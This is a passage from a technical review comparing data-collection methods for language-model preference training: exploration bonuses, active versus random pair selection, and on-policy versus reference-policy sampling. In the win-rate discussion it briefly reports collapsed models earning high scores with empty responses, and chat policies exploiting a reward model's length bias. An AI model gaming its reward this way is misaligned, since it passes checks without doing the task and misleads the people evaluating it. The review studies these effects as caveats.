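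Both results are about making more progress with each update. A fair test would give the two samplers equally good information about preferences and compare their progress per update. Neither theorem supports a claim that a method needs fewer labels.

### Good responses that the starting model rarely writes

With on-policy sampling, the judge compares only responses that the current policy generates. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can stall learning when the KL weight $\beta$ is small. For any $\beta$ below about 0.087, there is a problem with two possible responses on which online DPO can fail for $\frac{1}{2}e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds. With a probability that does not shrink as $\beta$ falls, every policy in those rounds stays at least 1/8 below the best achievable value of the KL-regularised objective.

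For example, suppose $\beta$ is 0.01 and there are two possible responses, a good one with a reward of one and another with a reward of zero. The reference policy generates the good one about once in 268,000 attempts. Until it appears, the judge sees the same text twice in every query, so the labels cannot change the policy. After 134,000 queries, there is still a 37% chance that the good response has never appeared. Yet the optimal policy would generate it almost every time, because at this value of $\beta$ one unit of reward multiplies a response's odds by $e^{100}$.

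Xie and colleagues note that offline DPO fails in the same way. Sampling from the current policy instead of the reference policy doesn't solve the problem, because the current policy starts out as the reference policy and can't learn about a response it never generates.

Their method, XPO, pairs a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy. It also adds an exploration bonus to the DPO loss:

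$$\alpha \sum_{i} \log \pi(\tilde{y}_i),$$

where $\tilde{y}_i$ are the responses that the reference policy wrote and $\alpha$ here is the weight of the bonus. Because training minimises the loss, this term pushes probability away from what the starting model already writes and towards everything else.

Xie and colleagues prove that, after $T$ labels, the shortfall of XPO's best policy is at most proportional to

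$$e^{2R}\sqrt{C/T},$$

leaving out logarithmic and other smaller factors. $R$ is the largest possible reward. $C$, the coverability coefficient, measures how well a single, ideally chosen distribution of responses could cover everything that any candidate policy might write. In the two-response problem, $C$ is at most two, since tossing a coin covers both responses. The bound has no factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, so the rarity of the good response under the reference policy does not ruin it.

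The guarantee assumes that the model can represent the optimal policy and that training finds the exact minimum of the loss. Xie and colleagues point out that this loss is not convex, and they expect it to become harder to minimise as $\beta$ falls. The bonus should help most when $\beta$ is small. For a language model, the general upper limit on $C$ is the number of possible responses, so the bound is informative only if the true value of $C$ is far smaller.

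### A bonus can also misdirect the queries

An exploration bonus does not guarantee useful comparisons. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows that optimistic methods can fail because of how they pair responses.

They first examine VPO, which has a bonus similar to XPO's but draws both responses from the current policy. Their problem has one response with a reward of one and two with a reward of zero, and the reference policy produces all three equally often. VPO's bonus favours reward estimates under which the policy could improve greatly on a fixed comparison policy, which here mostly produces the best response. If the first query doesn't include that response, VPO gives it the lowest possible reward estimate and gives at least one of the poor responses the highest. VPO then keeps comparing the two poor responses with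 each other.

With probability at least 0.16, VPO stays at least 1/2 below the optimum for $\frac{1}{2}e^{R/\beta}$ rounds, or about 11,000 rounds when $R/\beta = 10$. The simple baseline, reference-policy sampling, is a better way to collect data on this problem because it would have included the best response in five queries out of nine.

Li and Yan also construct a problem that is hard for XPO because XPO compares a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy. The reference policy almost always writes a worthless response. Two rare responses are far better, and one of them is slightly better than the other. Either one nearly always beats the worthless response, so those comparisons don't help to rank the two. However, the proven shortfall is small, at least 0.01 with probability at least 1/64. It can last for a number of rounds exponential in $R$, which is compatible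 with XPO's guarantee because that bound contains the factor $e^{2R}$.

Li and Yan's method compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous round's policy. As the policies improve, more of the comparisons are between two good responses. Li and Yan prove a bound on the method's regret, the shortfall added up over all $T$ rounds, that grows roughly as $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$. If the reference policy makes a good response $\kappa$ times rarer than a bad one, the bound grows with $\kappa^\beta$. For $\kappa = 10{,}000$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this factor is only about 2.5.

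The proof covers a setting without prompts, and its bound grows as a power of the number of possible responses. A language model has so many possible responses that the bound is too large to be useful, but the argument for comparing good responses with each other may still hold.

### The case for simple sampling

Wu and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about bonuses. Their greedy algorithm uses hybrid sampling, fits rewards to the labels by maximum likelihood, and adds no bonus. XPO would collect the same kind of pairs and fit the same kind of likelihood if its bonus weight were zero, so the disagreement is, in effect, about whether the loss should include that one term.

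Under the Bradley-Terry model, Wu and colleagues prove that regret grows at most logarithmically in $T$, so going from a thousand labels to a million roughly doubles the bound. The proof relies on the fact that the optimal policy can raise a response's probability by at most a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ over the reference policy, so a response that the optimal policy often produces can't be arbitrarily rare under the reference policy. Each query includes a fresh draw from the reference policy, so the algorithm eventually samples these responses.

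Relying on these draws introduces a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ into the bound. Wu and colleagues prove a related result for offline data. If both responses in each pair come from the reference policy, the number of labels needed for a shortfall of $\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, with a multiplier that includes $e^{2/\beta}$. Sampling from the reference policy is therefore enough by itself if $\beta$ is large and there are enough labels to cover this multiplier.

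The paper also reports small simulations with six possible responses and linear rewards. Regret grew at about the same rate with and without optimism, and was slightly higher without it. But the simulations set $\beta$ to one, where the extra factor is only 2.7, so an exploration bonus had very little to improve.

### Why the theorems disagree

The two sides mostly analyse different values of $\beta$. The table shows how quickly the situation changes, for rewards between zero and one.

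| $\beta$ | Largest increase in a response's probability, $e^{1/\beta}$ | Rounds for which online DPO can fail, $\frac{1}{2}e^{1/(8\beta)}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | theorem does not apply |
| 0.1 | 22,000 times | theorem does not apply |
| 0.05 | 490 million times | 6 |
| 0.02 | $5 \times 10^{21}$ times | 259 |
| 0.01 | $3 \times 10^{43}$ times | 134,000 |

When $\beta$ is one, a response that the reference policy produces once in a million samples will stay very rare under the optimal policy. Finding it would gain almost nothing, so simple sampling is enough. The same response could become the optimal policy's usual answer when $\beta$ is 0.01, and failing to find it could then mean missing most of the available reward.

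The theorems do not contradict each other, because the bound for greedy sampling allows a delay that grows with $e^{1/\beta}$, while the failure that Xie and colleagues prove lasts for a time that grows only with $e^{1/(8\beta)}$. Neither result is very informative for intermediate values of $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.05$, the greedy bound contains a factor of 490 million, and the proven failure of online DPO lasts only six rounds.

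In practice, $\beta$ can be small. Li and Yan cite optimal values of around 0.01 and 0.02 for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences. But the effect of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the rewards. A reward range of five with $\beta = 0.1$ allows the same increase in a response's probability as a range of one with $\beta = 0.02$. If a paper reports $\beta$ without the range of the judge's rewards, readers can't tell which theory is relevant.

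### Choosing problems that can test the theory

The other important quantity is how often the reference policy already produces a good response. With a simulated judge, researchers can estimate this before training, using little compute, by drawing many responses to a sample of prompts and scoring them. Suppose an experiment has 10,000 queries with two responses each. If the reference policy shows some useful behaviour in one response per thousand, sampling from that policy will produce it about 20 times. If the rate is one per million, there is only a 2% chance that the behaviour will appear at all.

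The theory for XPO predicts an advantage mainly when the starting model very rarely produces a good answer. Xie and colleagues give the example of new and correct proofs, which a model is unlikely to produce by chance. On everyday chat prompts, a supervised fine-tuned model may write a good answer within a few attempts, so finding that an exploration bonus made no difference there would be consistent with both theories. Likewise, a win on problems chosen because the starting model almost never solves them would be little evidence that the bonus helps on chat prompts.

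A more informative experiment would include both kinds of problem and at least two values of $\beta$. If the coverage explanation is right, the bonus should help most where good responses are rare and $\beta$ is small, and help less as good responses become more common or $\beta$ grows. A bonus that helped equally everywhere would probably work in some other way, perhaps by changing the effective strength of regularisation.

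A test of Li and Yan's argument needs prompts on which the reference policy does poorly and several better answers differ only slightly in quality. On these prompts, comparing answers from two recent policies should teach the model more than comparing the current policy's answers with the reference policy's. If the current and reference policies give answers of similar quality, the two ways of pairing may perform about equally well.

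## Does active selection beat random selection in experiments?

On ordinary prompts, active selection can in theory beat random selection, lose to it or make no difference, and experiments with language models have found all three. Two detailed comparisons from 2026 seem to contradict each other. In one, an active selector gained nothing over random pairs. In the other, two active selectors more than doubled the improvement from random pairs, although three others did worse than random. Much of the conflict probably arises because the responses came from different sources and the selectors favoured different pairs.

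### Twenty-seven settings without a consistent gain

Oh and colleagues trained four models with between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters. Their prompts covered harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction-following, with 10,000 examples of each. The labels came from six judges: three sizes of GPT-5 and the reward models DeBERTa (weak), Skywork (strong) and Beaver (specialised in safety). They tested 27 combinations of dataset, judge and model, without pairing every model with every judge, and ran each selector three times in each. They used the same judge to supply the labels and to measure the win rate against the supervised fine-tuned model.

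Their active selector, which filters prompts by entropy and pairs by the gap in implicit reward, follows a method from *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024). The table shows the number of settings in which each selector had the higher average win rate.

| Prompts | Settings | Random ahead | Active ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 12 | 6 | 6 |
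| Helpfulness | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Instruction-following | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| All | 27 | 17 | 10 |

Random selection beat active selection in all six settings with a GPT-5 judge, by 3 to 19 points. The widest gap was with Qwen3-1.7B on harmlessness prompts, where random selection reached a win rate of 85% and active selection 66%, with a spread of only about one point between runs. On instruction-following prompts, Qwen2.5-7B reached 53% to 58% with random selection, depending on which GPT-5 model judged. With active selection it reached 49% to 52%, so after training it was about as good as the model it started from.

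Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection brings a negligible improvement in win rate. It was a disadvantage with the GPT-5 judges, and it made each cycle of querying and updating take 20.2 times as long.

### Win rates that rose while models collapsed

The main exception is Gemma-2B on harmlessness prompts with the Beaver judge. Oh and colleagues measured each model's average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks before and after preference training. In this setting, accuracy changed by -9.55 ± 15.90 points with random selection and +0.06 ± 0.36 points with active selection (mean ± standard deviation over three runs). Active selection also had a higher average win rate, 76% compared with 55%.

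A standard deviation that large compared with the average suggests that one of the three runs with random selection went badly and the other two were fine. A loss of 28 points in one run and less than half a point in each of the others would give almost exactly these figures.

In one collapse with the same model and judge, the average response length fell from 206 characters at the start to 59 after 200 updates. From update 500 onwards, all sixteen sampled responses were empty. The win rate still rose above 70%, presumably because a safety judge scores an empty response as harmless. Under the DeBERTa judge, a collapsed Llama model responded to a question about what naphthalene does with a claim that an election had been fair.

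Accuracy could also fall without a total collapse. Qwen3-1.7B, trained on random pairs with DeBERTa as the judge, won 98% of comparisons on harmlessness prompts but lost 5.3 points of benchmark accuracy, and the loss was similar in all three runs. By win rate alone, this would have looked like one of the best results.

Collapses also explain nearly all of the active selector's wins. It led by more than five points in five of the 27 settings, and in each of those the random condition had lost more than nine points of accuracy on average, with a standard deviation of at least 14. In the other 22 settings, the active selector never led by more than three points.

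It is less clear that active selection prevents collapses. Average losses of more than nine points occurred in six settings with random selection and three with active selection, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection might steady training in fragile settings, but they don't recommend it as a default because of the extra resources it needs. A lower learning rate might have the same effect without those resources. They used one for Qwen2.5-7B, partly for stability, and neither condition collapsed, although the model and the judges were also different.

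### How far the negative result extends

The largest model had seven billion parameters, and Oh and colleagues tested only one active selector. They name both as limits of the study.

The label budget may also have suited random selection. Each run made 625 updates of 64 pairs. If each labelled pair was used in four updates, as the settings suggest, a run used about 10,000 labels, or one for every prompt in the pool. The theorem of Das and colleagues on missed prompts applies only when there are far fewer labels than prompts. The win rates also describe only the finished models, so they would not show an early advantage for active selection that later disappeared.

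With three runs per selector and a typical spread of three points, a difference of less than about seven points in a single setting could be noise. Active selection could therefore have a small benefit in some settings, but a small benefit across all 27 is less plausible because random selection was ahead in 17 of them.

Oh and colleagues attribute their result to the strength of modern pretrained models. On this view, preference training mostly adjusts a model's style, and almost any pair of the model's own responses is enough to teach that. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by comparing weakly and strongly pretrained models under otherwise equal conditions.

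### Choosing among responses from thirty models

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) collected preference data differently. Thirty open-weight models, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, answered about 60,000 prompts. For each prompt, a selector picked two of the thirty responses, and a large language model judged them. After every 64 prompts, the selector's reward model learned from the labels collected so far. The researchers waited until the dataset was complete before using it to train a policy, an eight-billion-parameter model called Tulu 3.

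This is active selection from a fixed source, since the policy in training generates none of the responses. The random condition picks two of the thirty responses with equal probability, so it is neither on-policy nor reference-policy sampling. A typical random pair comes from two models of very different ability.

The selectors rely on a reward model with twenty small output networks. Their average prediction for a response is $r(y)$, and the more they disagree, the wider the range between a lower bound $\underline{r}(y)$ and an upper bound $\overline{r}(y)$. Three selectors come from research on dueling bandits, a family of problems in which an algorithm learns which options are best by comparing two at a time:

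- InfoMax picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain.
- Double Thompson sampling takes the highest response from each of two random draws of rewards.
- MaxMinLCB picks the response with the best worst-case chance of winning and pairs it with its toughest opponent.

The other two, which Melikidze and colleagues designed, look for large differences in quality. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) takes the highest response from one random draw of rewards and the lowest from another. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest possible gap, which means maximising

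$$\sigma\big(\overline{r}(y) - \underline{r}(y')\big).$$

Melikidze and colleagues also include two rules without a learning loop. MaxMin has the judge score all thirty responses and pairs the best with the worst. DeltaQwen uses no judge and always pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, with the larger model's response labeled as preferred.

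In the table, the quality gap is the average difference between the judge's scores for the winner and the loser, each scored from 1 to 5. The policy columns give the average gain on four benchmarks scored from 0 to 1: school mathematics, following precise instructions, truthfulness, and AlpacaEval 2, a preference test judged by a language model. SimPO is a variant of DPO that adjusts for response length. The last column gives the gain on RewardBench 2 of a separate reward model trained on the same pairs.

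| Selector | Responses judged per prompt | Quality gap | Policy gain, DPO | Policy gain, SimPO | Reward-model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 0.18 | +0.016 | +0.007 | +0.230 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 0.27 | +0.023 | +0.103 | +0.224 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 0.51 | +0.016 | +0.013 | +0.297 |
| Random | 2 | 0.96 | +0.046 | +0.166 | +0.278 |
| DeltaQwen | 0 | 1.63 | +0.137 | +0.145 | +0.100 |
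| DeltaUCB | 2 | 2.59 | +0.120 | +0.175 | +0.339 |
| DRTS | 2 | 2.78 | +0.127 | +0.181 | +0.312 |
| MaxMin | 30 | 3.32 | +0.111 | +0.148 | +0.318 |

With DPO, every selector whose pairs had a larger quality gap than random pairs did better than random selection, and every selector with a smaller gap did worse. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB found excellent responses, as designed, but then compared them with each other, so the winner and loser were often almost equally good and DPO had little to learn from. The three bandit selectors also did worse than random selection on three further sets of prompts, while DRTS and DeltaUCB gained roughly two or three times as much as random selection on each.

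Double Thompson sampling did best for Dwaracherla and colleagues, but their finished system picks the best of many responses, so it has to rank good responses accurately. DPO doesn't have this selection step, which may be why double Thompson sampling helped in their experiment but hurt in the DPO experiment.

### How the ranking changes

The conclusion depends heavily on which selectors a paper tests. Melikidze and colleagues would have reported that random selection beats active selection if they had tested only the three bandit methods, and that active selection clearly wins if they had tested only DRTS and DeltaUCB. DeltaQwen beats both DRTS and DeltaUCB with DPO, and it uses no labels.

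Whether active selection beats random selection also depends on the outcome measured. DeltaQwen produced the best policy but by far the worst reward model, which gained +0.100 compared with +0.278 for random pairs. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the weak reward model to a lack of diversity, since all of DeltaQwen's responses come from two models in one family. The policy ranking also depends heavily on AlpacaEval 2, where gains were several times larger than on the other benchmarks. When only the other three are averaged, DRTS ranks first at +0.083, ahead of DeltaQwen at +0.077, while random pairs gain +0.036.

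The training loss matters at least as much as the selector. DRTS beat random selection by 0.081 with DPO, 0.035 with IPO and only 0.015 with SimPO. In a separate test on a standard dataset, SimPO results had a standard deviation of 0.015 across seeds, so the SimPO difference could be noise. Random pairs with SimPO also gave a better policy than any selector's pairs did with DPO, so a developer using DPO on random pairs would have gained more by switching to SimPO than by changing the selector.

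Those figures come from complete datasets of about 60,000 pairs, and active selection looks better on smaller ones. With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB gave better policies than 60,000 random pairs. With IPO and SimPO, random selection matched or nearly matched these methods only on large datasets.

The headline gains are somewhat smaller when the runs are repeated. Over five random seeds, the average policy gain was +0.114 for DRTS and +0.101 for DeltaUCB, still more than twice the figure for random pairs. On the reward-model benchmark, the averages were +0.277 and +0.282, almost the same as the +0.278 from the single run with random pairs. Melikidze and colleagues chose each active selector's settings by its benchmark results, which tends to inflate the headline run's results. They also used different settings for policies and reward models, so the repeated runs may not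 have used the best ones for reward models.

### Informative labels or useful training pairs?

Das and colleagues object to methods that choose one response carefully and the other at random. When the predicted gap between the two responses is large, the winner is easy to guess, so the label contains little information. But in an experiment by Melikidze and colleagues, pairs with predictable winners gave the best policies.

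These findings are compatible because a label that adds nothing to the selector's reward model can still help train the policy. The reward model may already predict correctly which response is better, but the policy starts with an implicit reward of zero for every response and has to learn the preference from scratch.

DeltaQwen takes this reasoning furthest by leaving out the judge. Its success with DPO suggests that much of the benefit of DRTS and DeltaUCB comes from the contrast within each pair, and less from finding especially informative labels. This result helps anyone building a dataset, but it differs from the usual claim that active learning makes each label more useful.

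The active selectors also had an advantage because their twenty output networks sit on top of Skywork-Reward-V2, a strong reward model already trained on other preference data. Random selection doesn't use this model. The new labels probably still mattered, because when Melikidze and colleagues used a larger model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series as the judge in early experiments, the resulting policies were significantly worse.

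### Positive results and their random baselines

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, report gains from active selection when the current policy writes the responses, as in the experiments of Oh and colleagues. Their selector estimates how far a pair would push the model's weights in a direction that earlier labels have not covered. It scores a pair by

$$\big\lVert \nabla \hat{r}(x, y_1) - \nabla \hat{r}(x, y_2) \big\rVert_{V^{-1}},$$

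where $\nabla \hat{r}$ is the gradient of the implicit reward with respect to the model's weights. The matrix $V$ accumulates the gradient differences of the pairs already chosen, so a pair that resembles them gets a low score.

In each round, the current policy generates three responses to each of 1,000 randomly chosen prompts, which gives 3,000 possible pairs. The selector picks 50 pairs for labelling. The random condition draws 50 pairs from the same kind of pool and trains in the same way, so it is a proper on-policy baseline with uniformly chosen prompts. The active condition chooses prompts and pairs together, so the comparison can't separate the effect of choosing prompts from the effect of choosing pairs.

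The experiments tested three models with two to seven billion parameters on summarizing Reddit posts and writing long answers to questions. The active selector earned higher average rewards than random selection throughout, but in one setting its lead had mostly disappeared by the last round. Lin and colleagues say that selectors tend to perform more alike on larger models and on very noisy data. They measured rewards on 100 prompts with the same reward model that had supplied the labels, so the results mainly show that the policy learned the reward model's preferences faster.

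Lin and colleagues also tested the selector of Muldrew and colleagues, from which Oh and colleagues derived theirs. It did well on Gemma-2B but worse than random selection on Llama-2-7B, where it started strongly and then fell behind. Early in training, the policy often misorders pairs with a wide gap in implicit reward, and it learns a lot from labels that correct these mistakes. Later it orders most of these pairs correctly, so DPO gives them little weight. If this explanation is right, it could also account for the poor results that Oh and colleagues found after 625 updates.

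The comparison in *ActiveDPO* with the method of Das and colleagues is less well controlled. Lin and colleagues write that their conditions differ only in how they select data, but they add in a footnote that the Das method kept its original responses, while their own method used new ones written by the current policy. The Das method's inconsistent results might therefore be due to old responses rather than poor selection.

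Das and colleagues had themselves reported large gains for the method. In their main experiments, they chose from a fixed dataset of pairs, so neither the active nor the random condition sampled from the current policy. With the small language model GPT-2 and 5,000 pairs of film-review texts, a reward model trained on an actively chosen 5% of the pairs was more accurate than one trained on a random 40%. A policy based on an actively chosen 10% beat one based on a random 40% in 60% of comparisons.

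Their second experiment used Gemma-2B and pairs of chat responses, and again produced a 60% win rate, this time with 2,000 labels on each side. The researchers chose the training set's mix of easy and hard pairs. Pairs with nearly equal rewards made up 56% of the set, compared with about 43% of the source collection, and pairs with a large reward gap made up 12.5%, compared with about 19%. Das and colleagues acknowledge that random selection is more likely to do badly on such a set. The experiment therefore shows that active selection can help when a pool contains many near-ties, but it probably overstates the benefit on the original data. They report no repeated runs for either experiment.

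Other methods change different parts of the procedure, so their results are relevant to different claims. According to Das and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) selects responses actively but not prompts. *Reviving the Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) applies information-theoretic selection to training reward models. A more accurate reward model does not guarantee a better policy, and DeltaQwen's results show that a better policy can accompany a less accurate reward model.

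### What could explain the conflict

The studies differ in several respects at once.

| | Who writes the responses | Model trained | Labels | Pairs the active selector favours | Result against random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | current policy | 1.7 to 7 billion parameters | about 10,000 per run | wide gap in the policy's own implicit reward | no consistent gain |
| Melikidze and colleagues, bandit selectors | thirty other models | 8 billion | about 60,000 | uncertain outcome, or two good responses | worse with DPO |
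| Melikidze and colleagues, gap selectors | thirty other models | 8 billion | about 60,000 | wide gap according to a separate reward model | much better with DPO, similar with SimPO |
| Lin and colleagues | current policy | 2 to 7 billion | 50 per round | unlike earlier pairs | better |
| Das and colleagues | fixed dataset | GPT-2 and Gemma-2B | 250 to 4,000 | unlike earlier pairs | better |

The source of the responses limits what a selector can achieve. Thirty models of very different sizes produce both very good and very bad answers to the same prompt, which a gap-seeking selector can pair. Responses from one policy are usually much more alike, so even the best pair has little contrast. This could explain why gap-seeking worked for Melikidze and colleagues but not for Oh and colleagues. It doesn't explain the gains of Lin and colleagues, whose pool contained only three responses per prompt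 from a single policy. But their selector could choose among 1,000 prompts in each round, so its advantage may have come mostly from the choice of prompts.

The two gap-seeking approaches also measure different gaps. A wide gap in the policy's own implicit reward identifies pairs on which the policy already has a firm preference, while a wide gap in a separate reward model's scores identifies pairs on which it should have one. Huang and colleagues subtract the policy's margin from the reward model's, which favours pairs with a wide reward-model gap and a narrow policy gap. Applying both scores to the same pool of on-policy responses would show whether the choice of gap or the source of the responses matters more.

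Active selection seems to have the advantage when the labelling budget is small. It most clearly beat random selection with a few hundred or a few thousand labels, and random selection often caught up later. A large pool of random pairs eventually includes most of the useful ones. Comparing only finished models, as Oh and colleagues did, gives random selection the most time to catch up.

Model strength is a weaker explanation. GPT-2 benefited greatly from active selection and modern small models often did not, which fits the argument about strong pretraining. But Melikidze and colleagues' eight-billion-parameter model also gained a great deal, though it was larger than any model Oh and colleagues trained. Asghari and colleagues also found that pairs chosen by disagreement beat random pairs with a nine-billion-parameter policy.

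The starting model may also affect which preference pairs are useful. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B on two separate sets of examples, then trained both versions on each of three preference datasets. One of these datasets gave the best win rate for one version and the worst for the other. If so, a selector that wins from one starting model could well lose from another.

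## Does adapting the data source beat sampling from the reference policy?

In most controlled comparisons with language models, on-policy sampling beats reference-policy sampling, sometimes by several points of win rate. It has a better record than active selection. How many labels on-policy sampling saves is much less clear, because the study with the largest reported saving also changed several other things.

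### What fresh responses add when little else changes

Shi and colleagues ran language-model experiments that varied little besides the sampler. They trained each model for three iterations. In each iteration, the sampler produced a pair of responses to every prompt in a fixed set, a reward model scored both, and the policy was trained on the scored pairs with DPO. The loss weighted both possible preferences by the probabilities implied by the scores, so the labels contained no random noise. They used the same reward model to compute win rates against the reference policy. The table shows these win rates on test prompts from two prompt sets, averaged over three random seeds.

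| Sampler | Safe-RLHF, 2 iterations | Safe-RLHF, 3 iterations | Iterative-Prompt, 2 iterations | Iterative-Prompt, 3 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the reference policy | 70.4% | 73.3% | 71.2% | 79.0% |
| Both from the current policy | 71.0% | 78.3% | 77.5% | 83.5% |
| One from each (hybrid) | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.3% | 82.1% |
| Shi and colleagues' mixed sampler | 71.9% | 80.7% | 77.7% | 84.4% |

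The 7.4-point improvement on Safe-RLHF reported in the abstract compares the mixed sampler with reference-policy sampling, the weakest baseline in the table. On-policy sampling alone beats reference-policy sampling by 5.0 points. Against the strongest baseline, hybrid sampling, the mixed sampler gains 2.0 points. On Iterative-Prompt, the reported gain of 5.4 points falls to 0.9 against on-policy sampling, which is less than the spread between seeds.

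The strongest baseline differs between the two prompt sets, so comparing against only one baseline would have overstated the gain on at least one set. For example, without the on-policy baseline, the mixed sampler would have appeared to lead by 2.3 points on Iterative-Prompt.

The ranking also depends on when training stops. On Safe-RLHF, on-policy sampling led reference-policy sampling by only 0.6 points after two iterations but by 5.0 after three. The two samplers start out identical, so it is unsurprising that the gap widened late. On Iterative-Prompt, hybrid sampling was 2.6 points ahead of the mixed sampler after two iterations and 2.3 points behind after three.

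### Why fresh responses might help

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, had already tested several explanations for the advantage of online methods over offline ones. They trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on human choices to serve as the judge, and used it to relabel the response pairs in four public datasets covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and chatbot conversations.

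The offline condition trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on those pairs. The online condition fitted a second preference model, also with 770 million parameters, to the same pairs. The current policy then generated new pairs, and this second model labelled them. Both conditions used IPO, a relative of DPO that pushes the gap between the winner's and loser's log-ratios towards a fixed target. The judge labelled no new responses in either condition, so the online condition used more computation but no more of the judge's labels.

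Tang and colleagues compared policies at the same KL divergence from the starting policy, since a policy that has moved further has had more opportunity both to improve and to over-optimise. At a given divergence, online training generally had a higher win rate than offline training on all four datasets, and its best win rate was also higher. The difference was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for the other two datasets. Unequal tuning is unlikely to explain it, because the online condition used one group of settings throughout, while the offline results pooled several learning rates, regularisation strengths and training lengths.

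The offline condition only approximates sampling from the reference policy. Other models or people wrote the responses, but Tang and colleagues fine-tuned the starting policy on all of them, so they treat the dataset as roughly a sample from that policy.

Online training may do better because it covers a wider variety of responses. To test this, the researchers saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them. This reproduced the online run when the pairs stayed in their original order, and slight shuffling did no harm. In random order, the pairs did little better than the original dataset, except on the chatbot conversations, where they nearly matched the online run. A pair therefore seems to help most when the policy trains on it while still likely to write something similar.

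Poor responses in the original datasets did not explain the gap either. Training offline on pairs generated by the final online policy produced a model only slightly better than the starting model, although the online policy was very good.

Another hypothesis was that online training benefits from classifying pairs more accurately. The separate preference model did classify pairs more accurately than a policy of the same size. But among the offline policies, accuracy had almost no relation to win rate. The online policies classified slightly fewer than half of the original pairs correctly, yet they wrote better responses than the offline policies, which classified 60% to 70% correctly. So accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is a poor substitute for testing a policy's responses.

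The form of the loss mattered more. Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with a loss that only imitates the winning response. Online training kept its advantage except on the chatbot conversations, but offline training on the shuffled online data now matched online training. This suggests the order of the data matters mainly for losses that push the winner and loser apart, such as DPO and IPO. Increasing the policy's size to 3 and then 11 billion parameters slowly narrowed the gap but did not close it.

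The last experiment varied the fixed dataset. Pairs with at least one response from the starting policy were more useful than pairs from two later policies, even when the later policies differed greatly in quality. The original dataset, which resembled the starting policy's own output, was also hard to beat. So if the source has to stay fixed, the reference policy is a reasonable choice. But Melikidze and colleagues successfully trained a policy on pairs of responses from thirty other models, with wide quality gaps within the pairs. The two studies used different models, judges and prompts, so it is unclear why their results disagree.

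### How fresh the responses need to be

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often the model that generates responses receives the latest weights. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on mathematics problems, where a program checked the answers, and separately on ordinary chat requests, where a reward model scored the responses. The table gives accuracy on Math500, a set of mathematics problems, and the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4o.

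| Training updates between refreshes | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| Never refreshed (offline) | 53.7% | 39.4% |
| 100 | 58.9% | too unstable |
| 10 | 57.2% | 61.1% |
| 5 | not tested | 58.5% |
| 1 (online) | 58.7% | 62.8% |

Refreshing the generator every ten updates gave nearly the same results as refreshing it after every update, which agrees with the finding that slight shuffling does no harm. A baseline whose source is slightly stale can therefore count as on-policy for practical purposes. Less frequent refreshing also makes experiments easier to run, because many machines can generate responses in parallel between refreshes.

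The chat experiment paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one in every condition, so it shows that updating the data source can help even when pairs are already selected by score. It does not measure the gain for a fixed label budget, because the reward model could score as many responses as training required. In some configurations, Lanchantin and colleagues updated the reference policy in the loss along with the generator, so part of the difference may come from the changing reference policy. Chat responses also grew longer during online training as the policy exploited the reward model's bias toward length. The length-adjusted win rate and a similar adjustment when choosing checkpoints should remove much of this effect.

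Fresh responses are not always better training data. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, compared a model's own responses with those in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, using the same preference model to label both. The figures are changes in length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 after one training iteration.

| Starting model | Own responses | UltraFeedback responses |
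|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +9.5 | +3.1 |
| Zephyr-7B | +5.6 | +12.7 |
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) | -1.6 | +0.2 |

After one iteration on UltraFeedback, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from a second iteration on its own responses but only 3.0 from more UltraFeedback data. Sun and colleagues suggest that alignment has two stages, in which a model benefits first from diverse responses, including ones it would not write itself, and later from high-quality responses close to its own.

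This result qualifies the case for on-policy sampling, but it doesn't favour reference-policy sampling. In iterative DPO, a model usually generates its pairs at the start of each iteration. If that happened here, the "own responses" in the first iteration were reference-policy samples from the starting model, and the table shows reference-policy sampling doing worse than an outside dataset for two of the three models. *Large Language Model Post-Training*, a 2026 overview, gives a related reason for caution when it describes online preference optimisation as limited by what the learner produces.

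Some developers still use a fixed source because it is cheaper. *OffSeeker* (2026), a project on research agents, had a fine-tuned starting model attempt each task several times. It then paired the two best attempts with the two worst and kept the pairs whose scores differed, about 21,000 in all. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) similarly generates a batch of pairs before training. It calls them on-policy, but if the generator is the starting model, they are samples from the reference policy.

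### The four conditions at Google DeepMind

Asghari and colleagues measured the benefit of adapting the data source by the number of labels it saves. Their "offline" condition is partly online by the standards of Tang and colleagues. The judge labels only the starting model's responses, and a reward model learns from those labels. The policy then trains on its own new responses, scored by the finished reward model. The two studies therefore measure different steps from offline to online training.

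| Condition | Source of the responses the judge labels | Source of the responses the policy trains on |
|---|---|---|
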